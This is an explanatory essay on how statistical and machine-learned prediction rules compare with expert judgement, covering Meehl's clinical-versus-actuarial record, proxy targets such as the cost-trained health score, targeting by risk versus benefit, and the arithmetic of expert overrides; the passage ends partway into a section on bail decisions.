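# Machine learning and human judgement in applied prediction: what optimised models miss

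## Predictive models and their record against experts

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and banks to estimate who will repay a loan. People worked out the oldest ones by hand, using a printed table. Most models now in use are learned models, in which a computer fits the rule to records of past cases.

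Since the 1920s, researchers have compared predictive rules with the judgement of professionals such as psychiatrists, parole interviewers, admissions committees, loan officers and doctors. The rules have mostly done as well as the professionals or better. Many practitioners never accepted this finding, and critics of machine-learned models now raise some of the same objections.

### How a model is made and used

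Suppose a hospital wants early warning of a dangerous infection. It starts with the records of past patients, which contain a set of inputs (age, temperature, pulse, blood results) and a target, the outcome to be predicted, which here is whether doctors later diagnosed the infection. The developers choose a general form for the rule, often a weighted sum of the inputs, and an objective, a number that measures how well the rule's predictions fit the recorded outcomes. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights and recalculates the objective over all these patients until it stops improving. A flexible rule can also fit chance patterns in the training records, which is called overfitting, so careful developers test the finished rule on patients whose records were not used in training.

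For a new patient, the model produces a risk score, usually a probability between 0 and 1. To turn that score into a recommendation, someone has to set a threshold, say 10 per cent, above which a nurse calls a doctor. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the simplest medical case, in which one treatment is better for the patient if the probability of illness reaches the threshold and another is better if it does not. The threshold depends on the patient's welfare, which is not in the training records. It criticises clinical researchers for normally treating prediction as a goal in itself and not as a step towards choosing a treatment.

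Once there is a threshold, one can count mistakes. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 30 have the infection, and a model that gives these results:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 58 | 76 |
| No alarm | 12 | 912 | 924 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the alarm sounds, here 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it stays silent, here 912 of 970, or 94 per cent. The nurse who hears the alarm cares about the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, which is 18 of 76, or 24 per cent. About three alarms in four are false because the infection is rare, and 6 per cent of the large healthy group is more patients than 60 per cent of the small ill group. If 300 of the 1,000 patients were infected, 81 per cent of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity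 and specificity.

Accuracy alone can mislead badly in such a setting. The model in the table classifies 930 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a device that never sounded an alarm would classify 970 correctly.

Two further measures, the AUROC and calibration, need no threshold. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called the AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model could halve every probability and keep the same AUROC. Checking its calibration would reveal the error. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the patients to whom it assigns a 20 per cent risk turn out to be ill. Calibration matters a good deal to anyone who acts on a threshold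 of 10 per cent.

### The criticism, and Meehl's question

Critics of these systems make three complaints. The first is that the objective is too narrow, because the model is trained to predict one recorded outcome while the decision serves several purposes, some of which leave no record. The second is that the inputs leave out things the person at the bedside or in the courtroom knows about the case. The third is that models lack prudence, by which the critics mean acting well under uncertainty, including weighing the consequences of an error, noticing what is still unknown, and sometimes waiting. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes a version of the first complaint from Angelina Wang and colleagues, who object that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone discover better interventions.

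The strongest evidence against these critics is older than the systems they have in mind. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Psychologists at the time disagreed over whether statistics had any bearing on a single patient. Gordon Allport had argued that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life make it certain either that he will or that he won't. Bradford Hill, an early advocate of the randomised clinical trial, countered that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be worthless too.

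Meehl's view was closer to Hill's, but he first narrowed the question to one that evidence could answer. He considered only predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would improve after shock therapy. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. The practitioner and the formula also had to use the same information, which could be of any kind, including interview notes or a nurse's remark that a patient seemed withdrawn. Meehl compared combining this information in the head with combining it by a fixed procedure that anyone could repeat. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) adds a rule to guard against overfitting. The formula had to be validated on new cases, give every input equal weight, or be based on a sample so large that chance hardly mattered.

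The last condition turned out to matter most. Meehl judged both sides by their average performance over many cases, so even a brilliant judgement about one patient counted as only one correct prediction.

### The record from 1928 to 2006

The earliest comparison came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence, earlier offences and whether the man had ever held a job, and gave each prisoner a point for every favourable one. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

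Burgess also compared his tally with prison psychiatrists' forecasts, but accounts of the comparison differ. Recht reports 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and attributes the smaller number to an error in Meehl's own book (1,000 was the number of cases from each of three prisons). In Recht's figures, 86 per cent of the tally's forecasts of success were right, against 85 and 80 per cent for the psychiatrists. Of its forecasts of failure, 51 per cent were right, against 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl have the psychiatrists slightly ahead on successes and far behind on failures. In both accounts, a crude count of points did at least as well overall as trained psychiatrists. The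 tally also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists left a sizable fraction undecided. These were most likely the hard cases, and omitting them would have raised the psychiatrists' percentages.

Later studies gave the practitioners more information. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

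Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, unusually clearly separates experts' ability to observe from their ability to combine their observations. Pathologists rated each biopsy slide on nine features they thought relevant, then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the same pathologists' nine ratings was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had seen useful information on the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating.

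Dawes and colleagues describe a parole study from Pennsylvania in which interviewers rated prisoners' prospects before release. Over the following year, about a quarter of those released failed in some way, and the best correlation between any of the interviewers' ratings and any outcome was 0.06. A formula using three background facts (offence type, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached 0.22. The formula did better than the interviewers but still predicted poorly. Much of what decides a parolee's future, such as which old friends he meets in his first days outside, happens after the board's decision, so no formula can draw it from the file.

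At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55 per cent of the graduate applicants whom the admissions committee went on to reject, and none of those it accepted. Before adopting the cut-off, he told his colleagues that it was already in force, but secretly included some applicants from below the line who had some other strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a real chance of admission. The cut-off therefore saved the committee work without changing its choices. The example still deserves more caution than Dawes and colleagues give it, because it cannot show whether the applicants below the line would have done well.

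*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), one of two meta-analyses that pooled the studies, covered research on health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl had described its method in 1996. The team found 136 studies with 617 comparisons and took the median difference within each study as its result. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 per cent of predictions correct against 50. In the 1996 count, 64 studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the practitioner. Recht gives the published shares as 46 per cent, 48 per cent and under 6 per cent. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate.

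In most of the studies, the practitioners had all the information the formula used and more, and in none did the formula have more than the practitioners. Training and experience made little or no difference to the results. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which practitioners reliably do better, but the eight studies in which practitioners did better had nothing obvious in common.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) compared mental health practitioners with statistical methods. Its strictest analysis covered 48 comparisons. Recht reports that 52 per cent of these favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent showed similar performance and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. Statistical methods raised accuracy by 13 per cent in that sample.

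Dawes and colleagues offer an explanation for why a trained expert with more information predicts less accurately than a weighted sum. They draw on research that splits experts' judgements into parts. Some of the variation is inconsistency, meaning that the expert would judge the same file differently on another day. Another part behaves like a weighted sum of the inputs, as if the expert were using a rough formula. The rest is consistent but doesn't fit a weighted sum, and presumably contains whatever we mean by intuition. In study after study, only the part that resembles a weighted sum correlated with what later happened, and the formula keeps that part and drops the others.

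### Medicine is closer to a draw

Newer reviews limited to medicine report more even results. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared how well doctors and statistical models predict the course of an illness. The median AUROC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors, and each group clearly outperformed the other about equally often.

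| Review | Compared | Model better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 studies, health and behaviour | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 comparisons, mental health | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues | 124 comparisons, medical prognosis | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since the last one counts statistically significant differences and Grove's team went by the size of the gap. The reviewers also judged 39 of the 41 studies behind the last row to be at high risk of bias. Still, a tie on ranking is very different from the older record. The models were better calibrated, though only four studies compared calibration. It seems that doctors can often tell which of two patients is in more danger about as well as a model can, but are worse at estimating each patient's probability of harm.

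*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies with 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgement. The rule never both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients. In 36 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed similar shares, and in 9 of those the rule raised fewer false alarms. Most of the remaining differences seemed to reflect different thresholds for clearing a patient. For example, in a study of 8,138 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, a checklist known as the PERC rule had a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent, while the doctors had 71 and 69 per cent. The checklist cleared 24 per cent of patients, of whom 1.3 per cent had a clot; the doctors cleared 67 per cent, of whom 3.0 per cent had one. Which is better depends on how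 many needless scans are acceptable to avoid one missed clot.

Part of the explanation may be that medical studies often break Meehl's condition of equal information. Dawes and colleagues had already noted medical exceptions in 1993. In one, an intensive care specialist beat the APACHE-II scoring system, but the specialist had also examined the patient and taken a history, and the system had information from neither. A later version of the system did beat doctors' judgement of who would survive to leave hospital. Extra information cannot be the whole explanation, because Sarbin's counsellors had it too and it did not help them. A physical examination probably reveals facts that predict the outcome better than an interview with a new student does. If so, the practitioner's advantage depends on the quality of the information that only he or she can see, and it will vary between fields.

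### Recht's derivation

Recht agrees with Meehl about the evidence and thinks the result should surprise nobody. He starts from the rules used to compare experts with models and works out what the best possible prediction method would look like under them.

There are *N* people. Each has a set of inputs *x* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster gives each person a prediction *p*. Before anything starts, the organisers fix a scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*). Recht speaks of a score, but he looks for the lowest value, so it is easier to think of a penalty for having predicted *p* when *y* occurred. The forecaster's result is the average penalty:

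average penalty = (1/*N*) × the sum of *S*(*p*, *y*) over all *N* people

Now comes the condition of equal and fixed data. Two people with identical inputs are indistinguishable to the forecaster, so they must get the same prediction. That allows us to sort everyone into groups with the same *x*. Let *n*(*x*) be the number of people in a group and *q*(*x*) the share of them for whom the event happened. Within the group everyone has the prediction *p*(*x*); a share *q*(*x*) of them brings the penalty for a 1, and the rest bring the penalty for a 0. The same average, added up group by group, is then

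average penalty = the sum over all groups of [*n*(*x*)/*N*] × { *q*(*x*) × *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + [1 − *q*(*x*)] × *S*(*p*(*x*), 0) }

The prediction for one group has no effect on any other group, so the forecaster can minimise each expression in curly brackets separately. Apart from the prediction, each expression contains only the group's outcome rate and the scoring function. Therefore, whatever scoring function the organisers picked, the best prediction depends only on how often the event happened among people with the same inputs.

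A common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between prediction and outcome, (*p* − *y*)². The expression in curly brackets then becomes *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero exactly when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast is the group's own rate. If 3 patients in 10 with a given chart fall ill, a forecast of 0.3 for each of them gives an average penalty of 0.21. If a doctor instead gives half of these patients 0.2 and the other half 0.4, on hunches unrelated to who falls ill, the average penalty rises to 0.22. The increase is small, but it recurs in every group and brings no benefit.

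In practice, no one knows the rates beforehand. The natural estimate is the rate among earlier people with the same inputs, which works to the extent that the future resembles the past. If there are signs that the rates have changed, Meehl's conditions require that the formula include that information too. If the new people are wholly unlike the earlier ones, neither the formula nor the clinician can predict reliably.

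Recht argues that once people agree on how to measure success, the measure determines the best procedure, and that procedure is a calculation. He calls this general phenomenon metrical determinism. He describes the contest between experts and statistical rules as a rigged game, and says that the rules are more accurate "almost by definition".

The algebra describes the best possible rule, and a fitted rule may fall well short of it. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors can combine in 2,097,152 ways, and he had 3,000 men, so nearly all of the combinations would have had no cases. He reduced these to 22 groups by counting points, but then could not find the true rate for each combination. Learned models make more sophisticated compromises but are limited by the same shortage of cases. Recht himself lists ways that fitting can go wrong: too few inputs, too many inputs, uninformative inputs and missing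 data. The near-draw in medicine therefore does not contradict the derivation. Nobody can deduce from the derivation that a given hospital's model beats its doctors, so someone has to compare the two directly.

### What this concedes to the critics

Practitioners often object that averages are irrelevant to the individual in front of them. Grove and Meehl reject this with the example of a dictator's prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one live round in six chambers or one with five. Even though he will play only once, he would be mad to think the choice made no difference. When only the odds are known, they should guide the decision in a single case. Grove and Meehl do admit a related difficulty, which is that any patient belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is not obvious which group should count. In Recht's derivation, the choice of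 inputs settles this before the model and the expert are compared.

The derivation holds *x* fixed, so it does not refute the complaint about missing context. A doctor may still know a relevant fact that is not in *x*. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts (his example was a regular cinema-goer with a broken leg), but he would not take their word for how often they were right. He wanted somebody to keep a record of how clinicians do when they say a case is different, and to ignore them if that record is worse than the table's. He therefore closed by writing that "always the actuary will have the final word".

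Prudence can require treating some errors as worse than others, but this is no argument for judgement over calculation. A scoring function can penalise a missed infection fifty times as heavily as a false alarm, and the derivation still holds. Prudence can also require declining to answer. Grove and his team left out comparisons in which practitioners could reserve judgement while the formula had to predict for everyone. That was fair, since a forecaster looks better by skipping the hard cases. But holding off and ordering another test is sometimes the right decision, and a comparison that requires an immediate answer in every case cannot show whether practitioners or formulas are better at recognising when to do so.

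The complaint about narrow objectives is the strongest, since the derivation takes the outcome *y* and the function *S* as given. Recht remarks that a family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that no actuarial evaluation captures, and that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average. But if critics can identify a missing benefit and someone can record it, the score can include it, and the calculation again outperforms the experts on the new score. The objection holds where nobody has recorded the benefit, or where people cannot agree on what it is worth.

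## What the model predicts and what the decision is for

Recht's derivation takes the outcome to be predicted as given, whether or not it was a sensible choice. A model can therefore be accurate and well calibrated but still recommend the wrong action when the outcome it predicts differs from what the decision is meant to achieve.

What a model predicts can differ from what the decision is for in three ways. First, the recorded outcome may be a proxy target, which only stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, a hospital may know what its patients cost but have no single record of how ill they are. Second, the outcome may be one of the decision's aims but leave out others, called omitted payoffs. Third, the decision may depend on how much difference an action would make, rather than how badly things will go without it. For example, a single appointment might remove a moderate danger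 to one patient, while nothing can help another who is in greater danger.

Proxy targets are hard to avoid. Malik (2020) argues in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* that anyone who studies society with numbers commits to using proxies for the things of interest. Even a hospital's infection alarm usually predicts whether doctors diagnosed an infection, which is a proxy for whether the patient had one. For sepsis, doctors also have competing definitions to choose from.

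A model can predict its target perfectly and still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose each unit of care costs one unit of money. Patient A needs 10 units but gets only half of them, perhaps because she can't take time off work, so she costs 5. Patient B needs 6 units, gets all of them and costs 6. The hospital has one place in a programme for its neediest patients. It uses a model that predicts cost perfectly and picks the patient with the higher predicted cost, so B gets the place even though A needs more care. More data would not help A, because the model already predicts cost without error. To put her first, the hospital would have to predict need instead of cost.

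### A health score trained on cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this pattern in a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year.

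The team studied the score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. The researchers also had the patients' health records, so they could compare the score with illness as well as cost.

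The model predicted its target, future costs, well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

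The difference arose because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Like patient A, these patients appeared healthier in a cost model because they had received less care.

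The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation of who would enter the programme if there were no health gap. The researchers replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase measures how large the gap was, but it is easy to misread as the result of a retrained model.

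A separate experiment tested the effect of changing the target. The team trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same method and without race, and varied only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
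|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients on the list. The patients on the new list also accounted for more of the illness among the hospital's patients, but for less of its spending. That is a real drawback for a programme meant partly to save money, so the manufacturer had a reason to predict cost. However, programmes like this work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care.

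There is little sign that doctors corrected the list by picking out the sicker patients, although the hospital showed them information from each patient's records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the team could not distinguish the difference from chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so this isn't a clean test of the doctors' judgement, but the result is discouraging for anyone who expects human review to make up for a poor target.

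After the researchers contacted it, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the model's target from cost to an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were planning to include the change in a later version of the product.

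### Payoffs that the target leaves out

Even if the target is exactly right and the prediction is perfect, somebody still has to decide what to do with it. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction means estimating how likely each possible state of the world is. Judgement, in their sense, means working out what each action would be worth in each state.

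In symbols, a person chooses an action *x* without knowing the state *θ*. The payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) is what the action is worth if that state turns out to be the true one, and the model supplies a signal *s* about the state. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff of *x* = the sum over all states *θ* of P(*θ* given *s*) × *u*(*x*, *θ*)

The model provides the probabilities. Economists normally treat the payoffs as known, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that a human has to spend time and effort discovering the payoffs in each state.

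They give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knew whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. When it is unsure, it needs to compare the harm of approving a fraud with the harm of refusing an honest customer. Suppose a fraud costs the bank £100 and a wrongly refused payment costs £2 in lost fees. If the probability of fraud is *p*, approving costs 100*p* on average and refusing costs 2(1 − *p*), so the bank should refuse whenever *p* is above about 2 per cent. The bank then finds that customers embarrassed at a till often close their accounts, and that the true cost of a wrong refusal is nearer £25. This raises the threshold to 20 per cent. The bank should now approve a payment with a 5 per cent chance of fraud, which it would previously have refused, although the prediction is the same.

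The customer's annoyance is an omitted payoff. A model trained only to recognise fraud does not account for it, however good the fraud records are. Prediction and decision are also separate in radiology, where a machine might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being there. The doctor still has to weigh the value of a biopsy in each case against the value of leaving the patient alone.

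A simplified version of the economists' formal model shows how the two jobs depend on each other. There are two equally likely states. A safe action always yields 5. In each state, a risky action yields either 10 or 0, and before exercising any judgement the decision-maker knows only that it has a 40 per cent chance of yielding 10.

With no help, she values the risky action at 4 and takes the safe 5. A perfect prediction of the state doesn't change her choice, because she still doesn't know the risky action's payoff in that state and still values it at 4. If she uses judgement to work out the payoffs but has no prediction, her average rises to 5.8, because she will sometimes discover that the risky action is better in both states. With both judgement and the prediction, she averages 7, so the prediction is now worth 1.2. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement each make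 the other more valuable, as long as judgement is not too difficult.

Working out payoffs is partly a prediction problem, though they assume it is not. The bank could record which customers leave after a refusal and train a second model to predict this. But however many account records it had, the bank could not work out from them how much it ought to care about a customer who was humiliated and stayed anyway.

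### Who is at risk and who would benefit

Health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most from extra care, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest need. A health score trained on illness would still rest on that untested assumption. Statisticians write *Y*(0) for what would happen to a person without help and *Y*(1) for what would happen with it. A risk model estimates the average of *Y*(0) among people with the same inputs. Deciding whom to enrol requires the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the effect of helping.

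Nobody's record shows their outcomes both with and without help, because each person either got the help or did not. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to estimate the difference. It assigns help by lot, which allows a fair comparison of similar people with and without it. A risk model needs only records from before the programme began, so it is much cheaper than a trial. This is largely why agencies use risk models to allocate aid after disasters, places in homelessness services and support for struggling pupils.

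Doctors have long selected patients for treatment by their risk. In *The High-benefit Approach*, Inoue (2025) points out that the patients at highest risk do not always gain most from treatment, and proposes selecting people by their estimated benefit instead. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a 2025 modelling study of Chinese adults, compares the two approaches for statins, which lower LDL cholesterol. Among people aged 40 to 60, those who qualified only because of high risk had an average LDL level of 2.4 mmol/L and systolic blood pressure of 165 mmHg, while those who qualified only because of high expected benefit averaged 4.0 mmol/L and 145 mmHg. People whose risk comes mainly from high blood pressure have less to gain from a cholesterol drug. The benefits were calculated rather than observed, so the study cannot show which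 approach would prevent more heart attacks in practice.

A trial among college students in New York measured both risk and benefit. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the priority deadline. In 2017 the City University of New York and the behavioural research group ideas42 sent text and email reminders to a random half of 25,167 students who had not yet renewed. The reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37 to 43 per cent. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the results to study which students the colleges should remind if they could remind only half. Because the reminders were assigned at random, they could estimate what any rule for choosing students would have achieved, and they tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

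Reminding the students least likely to file, the obvious rule, would have raised filing from 36.5 to about 38.5 per cent, less than a third of the gain from reminding everybody. Reminding half the students at random captures half of that gain, so targeting the students most at risk was considerably worse than choosing at random. A rule based on the estimated effect of the reminder reached 41.2 per cent, or 68 per cent of the full gain. Reminding the students *most* likely to file also did well.

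The best rule put students in the middle first and captured around 75 per cent of the gain. It came from a simple model in which a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same number. If that number were 1.5, a student's chance of filing would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, but only from 5 to 7.3 per cent or from 95 to 96.6 per cent. The students least likely to file probably needed more than a text message. Some had dropped out of college, and Athey and colleagues found that reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled.

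In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) compared the two approaches in five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and smaller classes in Tennessee schools. In most of the trials, though not in job training, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. Choosing by risk therefore probably beats choosing at random in many programmes. The student reminders may be unusual because a reminder is such a weak form of help.

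With the data the trials offered, choosing people by estimated benefit clearly beat choosing them by risk only in the Tennessee schools. To imitate a much better model of benefit, Sharma and Wilder then gave the method part of the outcomes in advance, which no real programme could do, and it beat choosing by risk in all five trials. A programme that aims to do the most good should therefore predict benefit, but many trials have too few people, or record too little about them, for anyone to predict it well. An agency that can estimate risk accurately but benefit only roughly has no easy choice. A trial of its own programme, even a modest one, would at least show whether the people at highest risk are the ones the programme helps.

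### Against predictive optimisation, and the reply

Some critics object to more than a poor choice of target. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. One of their examples is COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. They argue that these systems share a set of flaws that are hard to fix by technical means and that cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency sellers promise. They conclude that any such system should count as illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids the flaws. They also offer 27 questions that campaigners and developers can ask about a proposed system.

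In the 2024 version, which draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, Wang and colleagues changed their central claim to say that predictive optimisation will "fail on its own terms". This is easier to test, because one can check a system against the promises made for it. All four authors have since joined a much larger group, which includes Recht and Wilder, to work on the underlying problem. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) begin *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* by observing that developers build many automated decision systems to solve prediction problems.

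The evidence supports the critics most strongly when a decision depends on how much help would change the outcome. A policy based on an accurate forecast of who would miss the aid deadline did worse than chance, and a more accurate forecast would not have fixed it. The evidence is more mixed on proxy targets. The manufacturer of the health score removed most of the measured bias by training the model on a different target, which required no new technique, and Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases of this sort can be fixed.

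Obermeyer and colleagues could fix this target because the hospital had recorded illness as well as cost. They note that policing models predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police are looking, and that hiring models predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Police forces have no complete record of the offences people actually committed. In such cases, replacing the target means measuring something new, which may be slow, expensive or impossible.

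Removing a score that predicts the wrong thing leaves the decision to people, whose aims are often unstated and sometimes inconsistent. The doctors who enrolled patients in the care programme never had to write down whether they were choosing the sickest patients, the costliest or the ones most likely to turn up. Even a doctor who states an aim may not follow it steadily, because experts' judgements vary from one day to the next. Nobody could have retrained those doctors on a better target and measured the improvement, as was done with the model, which improved by 84 per cent.

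Writing an objective down at least gives people something definite to argue about. Sharma and Wilder, for example, considered officials who want to favour the worst off even if the total benefit is smaller. They gave people at higher risk more weight in the calculation and looked for the point at which choosing by risk became better than choosing by benefit. Where choosing by benefit worked at all, choosing by risk usually became better only when a person at the 75th percentile of risk counted for at least 4.5 times as much as a person at the 25th. A colleague can then ask an official whether they really hold that view. They may, or they may believe that the neediest have a claim to help regardless of how much it benefits them, which no weighting of benefits expresses.

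It seems fair to ask the developer to justify the target, since the developer chose it and usually has the data needed to check it. A written objective is useful only if someone reads it. Most large commercial models are closed to outsiders, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as unusual. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used health scores, including the one they studied, and measured accuracy by how well the scores predicted cost.

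## Facts the expert sees and the model does not

Even a model with the right target can use only the facts it is given. Suppose a rule based on past habits gives the man in Meehl's cinema example a 90 per cent chance of going tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction. More records of his evenings out would hardly improve the rule, because a broken leg is too rare to appear in them.

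A broken leg is an unusually easy exception because anybody can see the plaster cast and knows that the person will probably stay home for the evening. In a court or a hospital, the practitioner has to notice the unusual fact and correctly judge that it reverses the prediction. Whether a hospital should let its doctors override a model depends on how often they do both, and we can calculate how often is enough with simple arithmetic.

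### When an override pays

Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Of its 100 errors, 20 are exceptions that an expert could recognise at the time, and the other 80 have causes that nobody could have seen. An expert who overrides the rule in only those 20 cases raises the number of correct predictions to 920.

A second expert recognises the same 20 exceptions but also mistakes 60 ordinary cases for exceptions. The rule is right in about 92 per cent of ordinary cases (900 of 980), so it was probably right in 55 of these 60. By overriding all 60, the expert spoils 55 correct predictions and corrects 5 by luck. The total is now 870 (900 + 20 + 5 − 55). Although this expert spots every real exception, his employer would do better with the rule alone, which gets 900 cases right.

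In general, let *k* be the number of cases the expert overrides and *w* the share of them in which the rule was wrong. With only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the rule is wrong, so

change in correct predictions = *kw* − *k*(1 − *w*) = *k*(2*w* − 1)

Overrides help on balance only if *w*, the share of the expert's chosen cases in which the rule is wrong, is more than a half. For the first expert *w* was 100 per cent, and for the second it was 25 in 80, or 31 per cent. About 24 mistaken flags would have cancelled out the benefit of his 20 good ones.

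An expert who overrules a yes-or-no prediction rule for a whole group of cases improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong more than half the time in that group. Such groups are harder to find when the rule is more accurate. If the rule errs in 10 per cent of all cases, its error rate in the group must be more than five times its overall rate, whereas for a rule that errs in 30 per cent, 1.7 times is enough.

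The formula treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing an infection is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who overrides the model then needs to be right only one time in ten when raising an alarm, but nine times in ten when cancelling one. For the same reason, the developers should already have set the model to raise an alarm at a 10 per cent risk of infection, so the doctor still needs a fact the model lacks to move a patient's estimated risk across that threshold.

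Meehl wanted a record of clinicians' claimed exceptions, but this takes a long time to build when exceptions are rare. An expert whose overrides are right 60 per cent of the time needs about 100 of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If she overrides the rule in 2 per cent of cases, she needs 5,000 cases to reach that number. In many jobs, overriding the rule also prevents anyone from finding out whether the override was right.

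### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant at home may fail to appear in court or commit another crime. When a judge jails someone whose risk score was low enough for release, nobody learns whether that person would have done either if released.

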